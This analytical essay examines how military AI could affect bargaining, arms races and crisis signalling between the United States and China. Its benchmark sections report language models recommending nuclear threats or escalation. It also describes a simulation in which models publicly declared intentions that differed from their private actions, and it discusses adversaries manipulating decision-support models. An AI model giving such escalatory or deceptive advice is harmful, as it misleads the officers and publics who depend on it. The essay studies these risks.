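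The United States has the same difficulty proving that AI cuts planning from days to seconds. A state can make a claim more believable by taking a step such as mobilising troops or stationing them abroad, but only if a weaker or less determined state would be unwilling to do the same. Fearon points out that steps that meet this condition often carry a real risk of war. A bad language model runs on the same servers as a good one, so it is hard to think of a comparable step that would show a model is good.

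None of this makes war likely in any given year. States always have secrets and reasons to bluff, yet they seldom fight. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is much like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### What a hidden AI system would have to do

If war would destroy 0.08 of the value at stake for each side, bargains disappear only when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning are together too optimistic by more than 0.16. Suppose both sides would put their chances at 50% without AI, and A has built a system that B knows nothing about. Bargains would then disappear only if A believed that the system raised its chance of winning the whole war to more than 66%.

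Software would have to make a large difference in war to shift the odds that much. In a naval war where the fleet that finds the other first goes on to win 70% of the time, A has an even chance of winning if it has an even chance of finding B first. To raise its chance of winning above 66%, its system would have to raise its chance of finding B first above 90%. A model that made submarines easy to find might do that, but one that summarises reports a few minutes faster won't. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040 the armed forces would have a century's worth of progress, and submarines designed to stay hidden for decades could be obsolete before the last of them went on patrol. This is a thought experiment, not a forecast, but it shows the scale of change A would need.

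Fearon doubts that AI could do this to a country with nuclear weapons. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even AI far beyond today's would not make it safe to invade a nuclear power. Destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one attack would require a great many things to go right at once, and nobody can rehearse that. The rival can add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

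The inequality gives the same result, because its left side can never exceed 1. If a war would cost the two states together as much as the prize is worth, a bargain is possible however much they disagree about the odds of winning. Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which the states bid by risking nuclear war and the one that cares more may win.

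Hidden military AI seems most likely to prevent a bargain in smaller conflicts, such as a blockade or a clash in the Taiwan Strait. A government may expect such a conflict to stop well short of nuclear war, and may then judge the likely losses to be small compared with what it stands to gain.

This first route to war requires a state to underrate its rival. If B instead greatly overestimates A's targeting software, B expects to do worse in a war and settles for less, which makes a bargain easier to find. But overestimating a rival is dangerous in other ways, because fear can lead a state to arm itself or to attack before the rival grows any stronger.

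### Arming against the worst case

When two states each add a safety margin for what they don't know about the other, each one's margin gives the other a reason to build more. Say A and B each own 100 armed drones. Each can count the other's drones but cannot judge the software that directs them, and neither trusts its own software enough to rely on it. So each assumes that the other's drones may be worth 20% more than they look, and builds up to that level. After one round both have 120 drones. After five rounds both have 249, and the balance between them has not changed. Real budgets would slow this down, but neither side could easily stop first. As *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* puts it, "What one considers reasonable hedging appears to others as aggression."

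The United States began developing the atomic bomb because its leaders did not know how close Germany was to building one. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

The link from arms races to war is less clear. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reviews research with conflicting results. Early studies found that war often broke out where states had armed rapidly. A later study found no added risk from short bursts of arming, and another found none in races that involved nuclear weapons or bitter rivals. That last finding is mildly reassuring about the United States and China, though there have been few nuclear arms races to study. Fearon argues that an arms race doesn't explain a war by itself, because states that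 have armed heavily can still bargain. An arms race mainly wastes money, and it can push governments to field weapons before testing them properly.

### The missile gap

The best-known case of a country arming against a lead its rival didn't have comes from the late 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force already believed privately that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election, and in the spring of 1961 he sped up the American missile programmes.

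By then American satellites had begun to photograph Soviet territory. In June 1961 US intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers. In September, with better photographs, they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet Union actually had 4 missiles that year, and the United States had 40.

Khrushchev apparently hoped that the Americans would think they had lost the race and give way. They could not check his claim, so they built more missiles instead. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly sharing the truth. But no Soviet leader would have wanted to prove to Washington that one American attack might destroy nearly all Soviet long-range missiles.

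The case is weaker evidence about the effects of correcting a wrong estimate. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles, most of them built after the satellites had shown that the gap did not exist. The wrong estimate helped start the build-up, but it cannot be the main reason it continued. Kennedy's government had approved the programmes, the Air Force wanted still more missiles, and the Soviet Union was expected to catch up at some point. Correcting the estimate also exposed Soviet weakness. The Pentagon announced in October 1961 that the United States was ahead, and many historians count this exposure among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the following year.

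Satellites could not correct a mistaken belief in an "AI gap" in the same way, so it could last much longer.

### Attacking before the rival grows stronger

Fearon's other explanation for war applies even when neither state has secrets. A state that is about to become much stronger will be able to demand more later, and it can't credibly promise not to. Its declining rival may then prefer to fight now, while it still has a good chance of winning.

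Let p₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war now and p₂ its chance from next year on. Both states value each year's benefits at a fraction δ of the previous year's. The declining state's cost of war is c, where 1 is the value of controlling the whole prize for one year. It attacks now if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose δ = 0.9, each state has an even chance of winning a war today, and c = 0.8, which is 8% of the value of controlling the prize forever. The declining state attacks if it expects the rising state's chance of winning to exceed about 56% next year. If that chance rose by only one percentage point a year, the declining state would not attack, because the rising state could make up for each small step with concessions. It cannot make up for a big jump, because the most it can offer is the whole prize for one year, and after that it has no reason to keep making concessions.

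Both states in this model know the present and future odds perfectly. Real leaders act on the jump in a rival's strength that they expect, and secrecy makes matters worse because a hidden programme gives them little evidence for estimating it. A state whose AI is improving slowly may be unable to prove it.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. It gives more weight to broken promises than to hidden strength. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) argues that anyone who believes the first state to build such an AI would gain a decisive military advantage should also expect rivals to attack data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. The rivals might use cyber or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping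 the war small. The paper does not try to show that the belief is true. Katzke and Futerman think a state could avoid the risk of attack if its rivals failed to grasp what is at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if the rivals thought they might still win the race.

Beliefs about AI matter at least as much as the technology. Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a state could attack because it fears a rival will soon be able to disarm it, even if no AI could ever do so. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that raise or lower the risk of such an attack. Import AI, discussing a RAND report on the same question, said AI would make war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". This is awkward for government advisers, because a leader who takes AI more seriously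 may also be more tempted to attack.

Some writers want to use the threat of such attacks to keep AI projects in check. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects this approach and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Another, practical objection is that bombing a data centre can delay the training of a new model but does little against a finished one, which a few servers elsewhere can run. An attacker would also have to judge from outside how close the rival was to a breakthrough.

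### Iraq before 2003

Iraq shows how a rival can mistake hidden weakness for strength. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq secretly destroyed much of what it had without inspectors present, so it could not later prove that the weapons were gone. UN inspectors who returned in November 2002 found no stockpiles, but American officials took the gaps in Iraq's records as signs that it was hiding weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

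The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It concluded that Saddam Hussein had left outsiders unsure about his weapons largely because he did not want Iran to see how weak he was. He could not reassure Washington without also revealing that weakness to Tehran. The PLA could face the same difficulty, because if it convinced the Pentagon that its planning software worked badly, Taiwan would soon know too.

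The 2003 Iraq war is closer to a preventive war than to the case the inequality describes, in which both states expect to win. Washington correctly expected to defeat the Iraqi army quickly, but it was wrong about what weapons Iraq had and might have later. Writing about the earlier war over Kuwait, Fearon noted that Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had conquered Saudi Arabia. Washington feared the bargaining power that so much oil would have given Iraq. In 2003 many American officials similarly feared what Iraq could do with a nuclear weapon.

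A correct estimate of Iraq's weapons might have prevented the invasion, because the US government would have lost its main public argument for it. But some officials had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam, and they might have found another argument. Iraq is good evidence that a state can fail to prove its own weakness, but weaker evidence that this failure was enough to cause the war.

### Races in which knowledge adds to the danger

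These cases suggest that states would be safer if they knew more about each other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reached the opposite result for a race to build a powerful new AI. Their model works like this:

1. Each team has a capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
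3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score always wins.
4. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 1 − *e* if another team's does, where *e* is the enmity between them.

For two teams that hate losing as much as they hate disaster (*e* = 1), their formulas give these chances of disaster:

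| Maximum capability μ | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak. A weak team can win only if the other is weak too, which becomes rare as μ grows. When both teams know each other's capability, the leader cuts corners whenever the other team is close behind, and close races are more common than races between two weak teams.

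Even in this model, more knowledge can reduce the danger. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when the teams also know each other's. Two teams that could tolerate each other's success have less reason to take risks once they know how their capabilities compare.

Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed the assumption that the state with the best score always wins. In their model, a state with a lead of *d* wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*md*)), where e is now the mathematical constant and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With *m* = 1, a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time, so cutting corners hardly helps. With *m* = 50, the same lead wins 99% of the time. In the example they plot, shared knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins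 about 65% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues' result is the extreme case, in which any lead, however small, guarantees a win.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also give historical examples. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the Americans that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in satellites, and Eisenhower, who had not made speed a priority, sped up the American programme. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race, because its rivals did not know they were behind. The researchers chose these examples to fit their model, so the examples illustrate the model but do not test it.

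The size of the lead also affects how dangerous a race is. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing one is not very capable, the trailing rival doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that this research also found that a larger gap makes the race more dangerous between bitter enemies but safer between milder rivals.

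### When doubt makes states careful

In both race models, the situation is safest when no state knows any state's capability, including its own. A state that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would help. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a lower limit on risk, since real states know something about their own programmes. But armed forces come close to it in some respects. If neither the American nor the Chinese navy knows how its software would perform once satellites and data links began to fail, both have a reason to avoid a war that would test it.

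Doubt about a rival's strength can lead to war or an arms race when one side knows something the other does not. Two admirals with the same doubts and the same information should agree on the odds, so their estimates of their own side's chance of winning will add up to 1. They may disagree if one of them has tested the software in secret and the other has not.

Whether such a disagreement rules out a bargain also depends heavily on how leaders feel about risk. The example above assumed that they care only about the average outcome. Suppose instead that a leader values a share *x* of what is in dispute at √*x*, so that a guaranteed quarter is worth as much to them as a 50% chance of getting everything. Two such leaders who each put their chance of winning at 60% would each settle for 36% (0.6²), even if fighting did neither side any damage. Together they would need only 72%, so the disagreement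 that ruled out every bargain in the earlier example would now leave 28% to spare. Fearon thinks most leaders dislike this kind of risk because they can lose power if they lose a war, though he allows that Hitler may have been an exception.

Kreps and colleagues disagree among themselves about what follows for AI. Sarah Kreps believes that a long period of doubt before very capable AI arrives is more dangerous than its arrival. She cites the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She therefore favours fast development that rivals can observe. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the problem because competitors in a hurry skip safety work. The early Cold War doesn't settle the disagreement. Despite the crises, the two countries never went to war with each other,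 which an advocate of caution could also cite.

### What the United States and China are racing for

The models reach different conclusions partly because they deal with different dangers. Fearon's model is about the decision to fight. The race models are about accidents with rushed technology and do not include the possibility of starting a war. Both kinds of model could be right about the same two countries. If China learned exactly how good American targeting software was, it might become less likely to misjudge its chances in a war but more likely to connect its own software to weapons before testing it.

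The strength of the second effect would depend on how decisive a small lead is. In base models, the two countries are only months apart and each can measure the other's public models, the situation Armstrong and colleagues found most dangerous. But the base model is only one of the four layers, so a few months' lead in it seldom decides what an armed force can do. By Emery-Xu and colleagues' reasoning, shared knowledge should therefore be safer on balance for most military uses. Cyber operations may be an exception. The first side to find a serious flaw can use it or patch it before the other knows it exists, so even a short lead may be worth cutting corners for.

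## How hidden decision-support models can distort signals in a crisis

Two governments could know each other's strength exactly and still misread each other's intentions. In a crisis, each sends signals (acts or statements meant to show what it will do), such as sending a warship as a threat or calling one back as a reassurance. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling to explain that a threat works only if the rival understands it, believes it and cares about the consequences. The sender therefore has to know something about the people on the other side. If those people first learn of the signal from a language model's summary, the sender also has to guess what the summary will contain, usually without knowing which model wrote it or from what material.

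### One naval signal, step by step

Suppose Chinese forces are exercising around Taiwan. Washington wants Beijing to understand that it will protect merchant ships but will not attack. It sends two destroyers to escort tankers, keeps its aircraft carrier far out in the Pacific and announces the escort. The signal might reach a Chinese commander like this:

1. American officials choose destroyers because they expect a Chinese admiral to see an escort as defensive. But destroyers also carry cruise missiles, so the same two ships could begin an attack.
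2. Chinese satellites and radar pick up the destroyers. The more reassuring half of the signal is the carrier's absence, which is harder to detect. An image without a carrier may only mean that the satellite looked in the wrong place.
3. Software turns the tracks into text, and a language model summarises them together with the day's news. The news includes a senator's call for a blockade of China. The model puts the senator and the "missile destroyers" in its first sentence, lists a strike as one possible explanation and leaves the announcement of the escort until the end.
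4. A staff officer has ten minutes to brief the commander and shortens "one possible explanation is preparation for a strike" to "possible strike preparation". A more experienced officer might remember a similar escort the year before and correct the summary.
5. The commander sees one line and orders missile units to leave their bases. American satellites photograph the move, and an American model summarises it for an American officer.

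Human staffs have always garbled messages, and every step except the third could go wrong without AI. But American officials have studied Chinese officers for decades, and they know almost nothing about China's decision-support software.

Suppose the commander starts with a 20% estimate that the Americans will attack, and that a state keeps its carrier away 80% of the time when it plans no attack and 20% of the time when it does. If the commander learns that the carrier is staying away, the estimate should fall to 0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), or about 6%. If the software wrongly reports that the carrier is approaching and the commander believes it, the estimate rises to 50%. The Americans, who kept the carrier away as a reassurance, will assume that the estimate is 6%.

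A commander who knew that the software got this wrong 30% of the time would be less alarmed by the false report and would put the chance of attack at 29%. But a correct report would then lower the estimate only to 13%, so genuine reassurances would also be much less effective.

### Signals between Washington and Beijing

In its procurement requests, the PLA has asked for software that gathers news, social media posts and business data to forecast political tension and unrest. Some requests were for analysing public mood across the whole internet, and at least one was for helping commanders plan responses to "major international and domestic events". Based on these requests, Probasco and colleagues argue that the United States will need new ways of sending diplomatic and military signals to China if Chinese leaders come to depend on such systems. They do not know whether the PLA has put any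 of these systems into use.

Open sources are a particular problem because a government controls little of what they contain. A Chinese diplomat knows that a US senator cannot order a blockade, but a program that counts hostile statements might give a senator's statements as much weight as the president's. It could also fail to account for the cost of a signal, which often makes the signal believable. Moving a carrier costs far more than issuing a press release, yet each may take up one sentence in a summary.

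An experiment on a small OpenAI model suggests which details might matter most. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, described five possible military interventions to GPT-4o mini, including a great power's invasion of an island it claims, and varied seven facts about each. Over 64,000 runs, the model scored its willingness to invade from 0 to 100. High domestic support raised the score by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23, while universal international condemnation lowered it by only about 10. If a Chinese system predicted American behaviour in a similar way, a poll showing that Americans did not want to fight could affect its prediction more than the deployment of an aircraft carrier. But Chupilkin asked the model what it would do, not to predict what a real government would do.

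Chinese signals to the United States can go wrong in the same way. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American projects that use language models for planning. One, Thunderforge, is meant to draft operation plans and run automated war games, first for the commands responsible for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Another, Defense Llama, is a version of Meta's Llama 3 fine-tuned for planning and for analysing adversaries.

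Decision-support models may have to interpret signals that are ambiguous even to specialists. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, has a stock phrase for telling a rival that it cannot later claim it wasn't warned. It printed the phrase shortly before China invaded Vietnam in 1979, and again in 2019 during a trade dispute with the United States. A model that relied on the first case would warn of military action, while one that relied on the second might ignore a real threat. An article from NDU Press (2023), the US National Defense University's publisher, found that PLA writers want to deter escalation and prepare the battlefield at the same time, but had not assessed which of their deterrent activities a rival might interpret as escalation.

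### What models recommend in invented crises

In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models play imaginary countries in crises and found that the models tended to escalate. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI then built a much larger test, described in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025). They wrote 400 scenarios, a quarter of them about escalation, and put different countries into each, which produced 66,473 questions. In one scenario, a state that has declared a border treaty void must either accept its neighbour's refusal to reopen the matter or send troops into the disputed area.

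Of the seven models tested, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama 3.1 recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The advice also depended on which country it was for. When the only options were to use force or not, the three more aggressive models recommended force more than half of the time for the United States and Britain. No model recommended it that often for China, Russia or India. The benchmark did not test predictions, but if a model's predictions follow the same pattern as its advice, a Chinese officer who asks what Washington will do next may get a more alarming answer than an American officer who asks about Beijing.

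Ahead of President Trump's planned meeting with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, two of the researchers warned about DeepSeek. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* reported that in a new study of seven models, DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10% of the time, and DeepSeek and Qwen recommended threatening to use them around 20% of the time.

The full benchmark confirmed DeepSeek's figure for threats but not its figure for use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models 9,514 questions five times each, which gave 380,560 responses. The questions came from 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those, the model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose among five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. These are the results for escalation, in per cent:

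| Model | Threaten nuclear force | Use nuclear weapons | Prompts with the same answer in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | 0 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.6 | 0.8 | 25 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.7 | 0.7 | 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3 | 1.9 | 72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 21.9 | 1.0 | 31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1 | less than 0.01 | 47 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.0 | 0.7 | 36 |
| Qwen3 | 14.6 | 0.9 | 37 |

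DeepSeek chose nuclear use in fewer than 1% of responses, less than a tenth of the figure in the May article. A different version of the model or a different set of scenarios might explain the gap. The later figure deserves more trust because the researchers have published the scenarios and the responses. The May article also said that DeepSeek and Qwen were the most likely to advise states to acquire nuclear weapons. In the full benchmark, every model advised against it at least about 99% of the time.

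The results also do not support a general claim that Chinese models are more aggressive. Zhipu's GLM chose nuclear options most often, but ERNIE, from Baidu, another Chinese company, chose them least often.

The last column of the table may matter more for signalling than the nuclear columns. DeepSeek gave the same answer five times for only a quarter of the escalation prompts, and for 42% of them it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model labels a ship movement hostile in 30% of runs, an officer who asks once has a 30% chance of getting an alarming answer and no sign that the next run might differ. Asking five times would reveal the disagreement 83% of the time.

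Small additions to the prompt also changed some models' choices. The researchers added one sentence saying that the situation threatened the state's survival and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. DeepSeek then chose nuclear options 8.3 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.2 and GLM about 4 points more often. The other five models' choices did not change significantly.

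### How models interpret signals

These benchmarks measure what a model recommends after someone has described the situation to it. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested something closer to interpretation. The researchers gave models news reports on the crisis between the United States and Iran, cut off at 11 points in time, and asked 42 questions about what would happen next. The war began after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the outcome.

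On 27 February, the day before the American and Israeli strikes, all the models received the same articles. They all rated strikes likely because of the size of the American build-up. Their answers differed on a separate question about whether Washington might prefer sanctions or diplomacy. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash cited reports of progress at the talks in Geneva and treated the build-up mainly as a way to gain leverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave diplomacy a much lower probability, reasoning that the deployment had become too large for Washington to withdraw without losing credibility.

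Claude's answer was closer to what happened, but a single case does not show that it interprets signals better. Gemini's answers are a clearer warning for a military staff because they changed with the question. The first presented the build-up as real preparation for a campaign, and the second presented it as pressure for a deal. The officer's choice of question or model could therefore decide which interpretation reaches the commander. The Pentagon has since replaced Claude in Maven with ChatGPT and Grok, and a Chinese planner cannot know whether the same signal would now produce a different summary.

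In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model publicly declared an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to make concessions or withdraw. Every game ended with a winner, which may have encouraged the models to press on.

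Payne's game also included accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that model. To its rival, the action looked like a broken promise. One model's response attributed such mismatches to either deception or poor impulse control and concluded, "we should assume the former". Real accidents could cause the same difficulty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a warning that de-escalation would be exceedingly hard if a military AI system caused an accident and the other side took it for aggression.

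### Testing a signal before sending it

Because DeepSeek is open-weight, American officials could download it, give it a draft statement and see how it summarises the text. But they would have to guess the PLA's prompt, the other documents it gives the model and the version it uses, and DeepSeek's answers vary even when all of these stay the same. Chinese officials cannot run this test on the version of ChatGPT inside Maven.

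A government that learns which wording makes its rival's model report peaceful intentions can also use that wording before an attack. The rival would then have good reason to ignore it because, as in Fearon's account of bluffing, words don't reassure if an aggressor could use them just as easily.

### What the tests cannot show

All these experiments used public models, but an armed force may fine-tune its model on doctrine, give it classified reports and forbid it to make recommendations. Drinkall, who ran 90 simulations of conflict with three models, does not claim to predict how adapted military systems would behave. By December 2026 both countries also had stronger models than any tested in the nuclear benchmark.

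Prompts and settings can change the results as much as the choice of model does. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' war game with a small Mistral model, running it ten times for each setting. They first lowered the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, from 1 to almost 0, and the average escalation score fell by 48%. In a separate test, they added fewer than 50 words telling the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting. The score fell by 57%, and the model stopped choosing nuclear actions. Giving the model a summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The study cannot establish that with one small model and a simple game, but it does show that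 a high escalation score in a public test may be a poor guide to how a carefully prepared system would behave.

The form of the task also affects how a model responds. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared people with a language model in a war game between the United States and China and found that their choices overlapped considerably. But the model's aggressiveness changed depending on whether the researchers asked it to simulate a discussion among the players or to state what the team would do.

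Benchmarks of this kind have no correct answers, because experts disagree about when a state should threaten force. Jensen and colleagues did not put their nuclear scenarios to human experts, so the results don't show whether DeepSeek threatens nuclear force more readily than human experts would. They also asked every question in English, while a PLA officer would presumably use Chinese.

All this may also matter less than it seems. In early 2023 CSIS ran crisis games with human players and randomly varied the rival's use of AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports no observable effect on the players' strategies, and players still tried to combine diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools. This is useful evidence against the idea that uncertainty about a rival's AI makes leaders reckless. But the games examined how people react to a rival's level of AI, not what happens when software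 gives them a false account of the rival's actions.

### When officers trust the advice too much

An officer can overrule a model, but an officer who has read only the model's summary may have no independent view to compare it with. Stanislav Petrov had such a view on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov, the duty officer, judged the report a false alarm, partly because he did not expect a real attack to begin with so few.

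A language model can also be harder to doubt than a warning light, because it gives reasons. A staff officer who would question the bare label "hostile" may accept it when three fluent paragraphs explain it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that models with uneven abilities may overlook things that people grasp intuitively, that adversaries can manipulate these models, and that leaders who don't recognise these limits may rely on the models too much in a crisis. The paper doesn't test this argument experimentally, and it acknowledges that handing decisions to AI could also make them more rational.

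Probasco and colleagues fear that overreliance on decision-support models would increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation. The PLA may be especially exposed because it has a low opinion of its officers. An officer would need courage to overrule software that superiors bought to correct their staff's judgment.

### How good decision support could reduce misreading

People misread signals even without software because they get tired, remember the rival's last insult, and stop looking once they have found an explanation. A model can help by searching ten years of ship movements in seconds and showing that the rival's destroyers make the same journey every spring. It can also display the original wording of a statement beside the translation, or list peaceful explanations that an anxious staff has forgotten.

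There is some evidence that models can avoid taking angry rhetoric at face value. When Iranian officials threatened unlimited retaliation after the strikes of 28 February, the models in Li and colleagues' experiment mostly discounted the threats. They predicted that Iran would aim at military targets, because indiscriminate bombing would invite a response that could destroy the regime. Such analysis could help an officer under pressure.

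Faster analysis helps only if someone uses the time it saves. Elbaum and Panter point out that crisis bargaining often requires leaders to slow down and imagine the other side's position. A summary that arrives an hour earlier could give a commander an extra hour to call Washington or to prepare an attack.

Staff can catch more misread signals if the officer interprets each one before seeing the model's reading. Suppose an officer misreads 20% of signals and a model misreads 10%, and their mistakes are independent. They would disagree about 26% of signals, which the staff could examine more closely, and both would be wrong about only 2%. If the officer always accepts the model's reading, the staff misreads 10%. That is still better than the officer alone, but the staff would have no disagreements to show which signals to check.

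## What could reduce the uncertainty without exposing secrets

The United States and China would misjudge each other less often if each could inspect the other's military AI, but inspection may also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this trade-off is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. If detecting cheating on an agreement takes more inspection than a state can safely allow, both sides will keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

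Iraq, one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, had good reason to fear inspectors. American spies worked undercover on UN inspection teams there in the 1990s, as US officials acknowledged in 1999. Some of the Iraqi organisations that hid weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so learning how they worked also meant learning something about how to reach him.

Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating can require an army to reveal more than it is willing to show. Suppose an army has promised to give up a certain kind of AI system but secretly keeps three of them among the many systems it runs. Inspectors who examine a random fraction *s* of all the systems find at least one of the three with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)³. To catch the army 80% of the time, they have to examine about 42% of its systems, and an honest army would have to show them just as many. If no army will show more than 20%, inspectors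 will miss all three banned systems about half the time.

Verification exposes fewer secrets when inspectors can count something without studying it. Under the START treaties, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the warheads' design.

### What an inspector of a military model would see

Counting is no use with a language model, because one copy can serve a whole headquarters. To check a promise about a targeting assistant, an inspector would need to know how it works and what officers do with it. That means looking at some of the following:

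- **Prompts.** A week of questions about one strait would tell a rival a good deal about the plans for it.
- **Documents and data feeds.** A rival that knew the sources could jam or falsify them.
- **Logs.** The record of what the assistant suggested and what officers approved is also a list of targets.
- **Parameters.** An inspector who has examined a missile can't take it home, but a copied model works as well as the original, and the rival could practise fooling it.

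Inspecting a model would reveal more than inspecting a missile, and the result would be out of date sooner, because the army could install a different model the next morning.

The side that thinks it is weaker usually has more to lose from openness. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). With military AI, each side may think it is the weaker one because it knows its own failures better than the other's, in which case neither would want to disclose information first.

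### Talks and statements from 2024 to September 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The White House said the Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while Beijing said its delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments announced no second round while Joe Biden was president.

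The clearest commitment so far came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The commitment covers only that decision, so each side remains free to use AI in early warning, conventional targeting and the briefings that leaders would read before making it.

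In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to launch new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). In July a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said Beijing was willing to carry out the two leaders' "important consensus" on AI, but didn't say what the consensus was.

The first round of talks on AI took place in New York in September, as part of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the Chinese Commerce Ministry's announcement. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the discussion, according to the state broadcaster CCTV, but neither man commands any forces or runs a weapons programme.

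Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 and 26 September the two governments described the results in nearly the same words. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ in three ways:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
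| New communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

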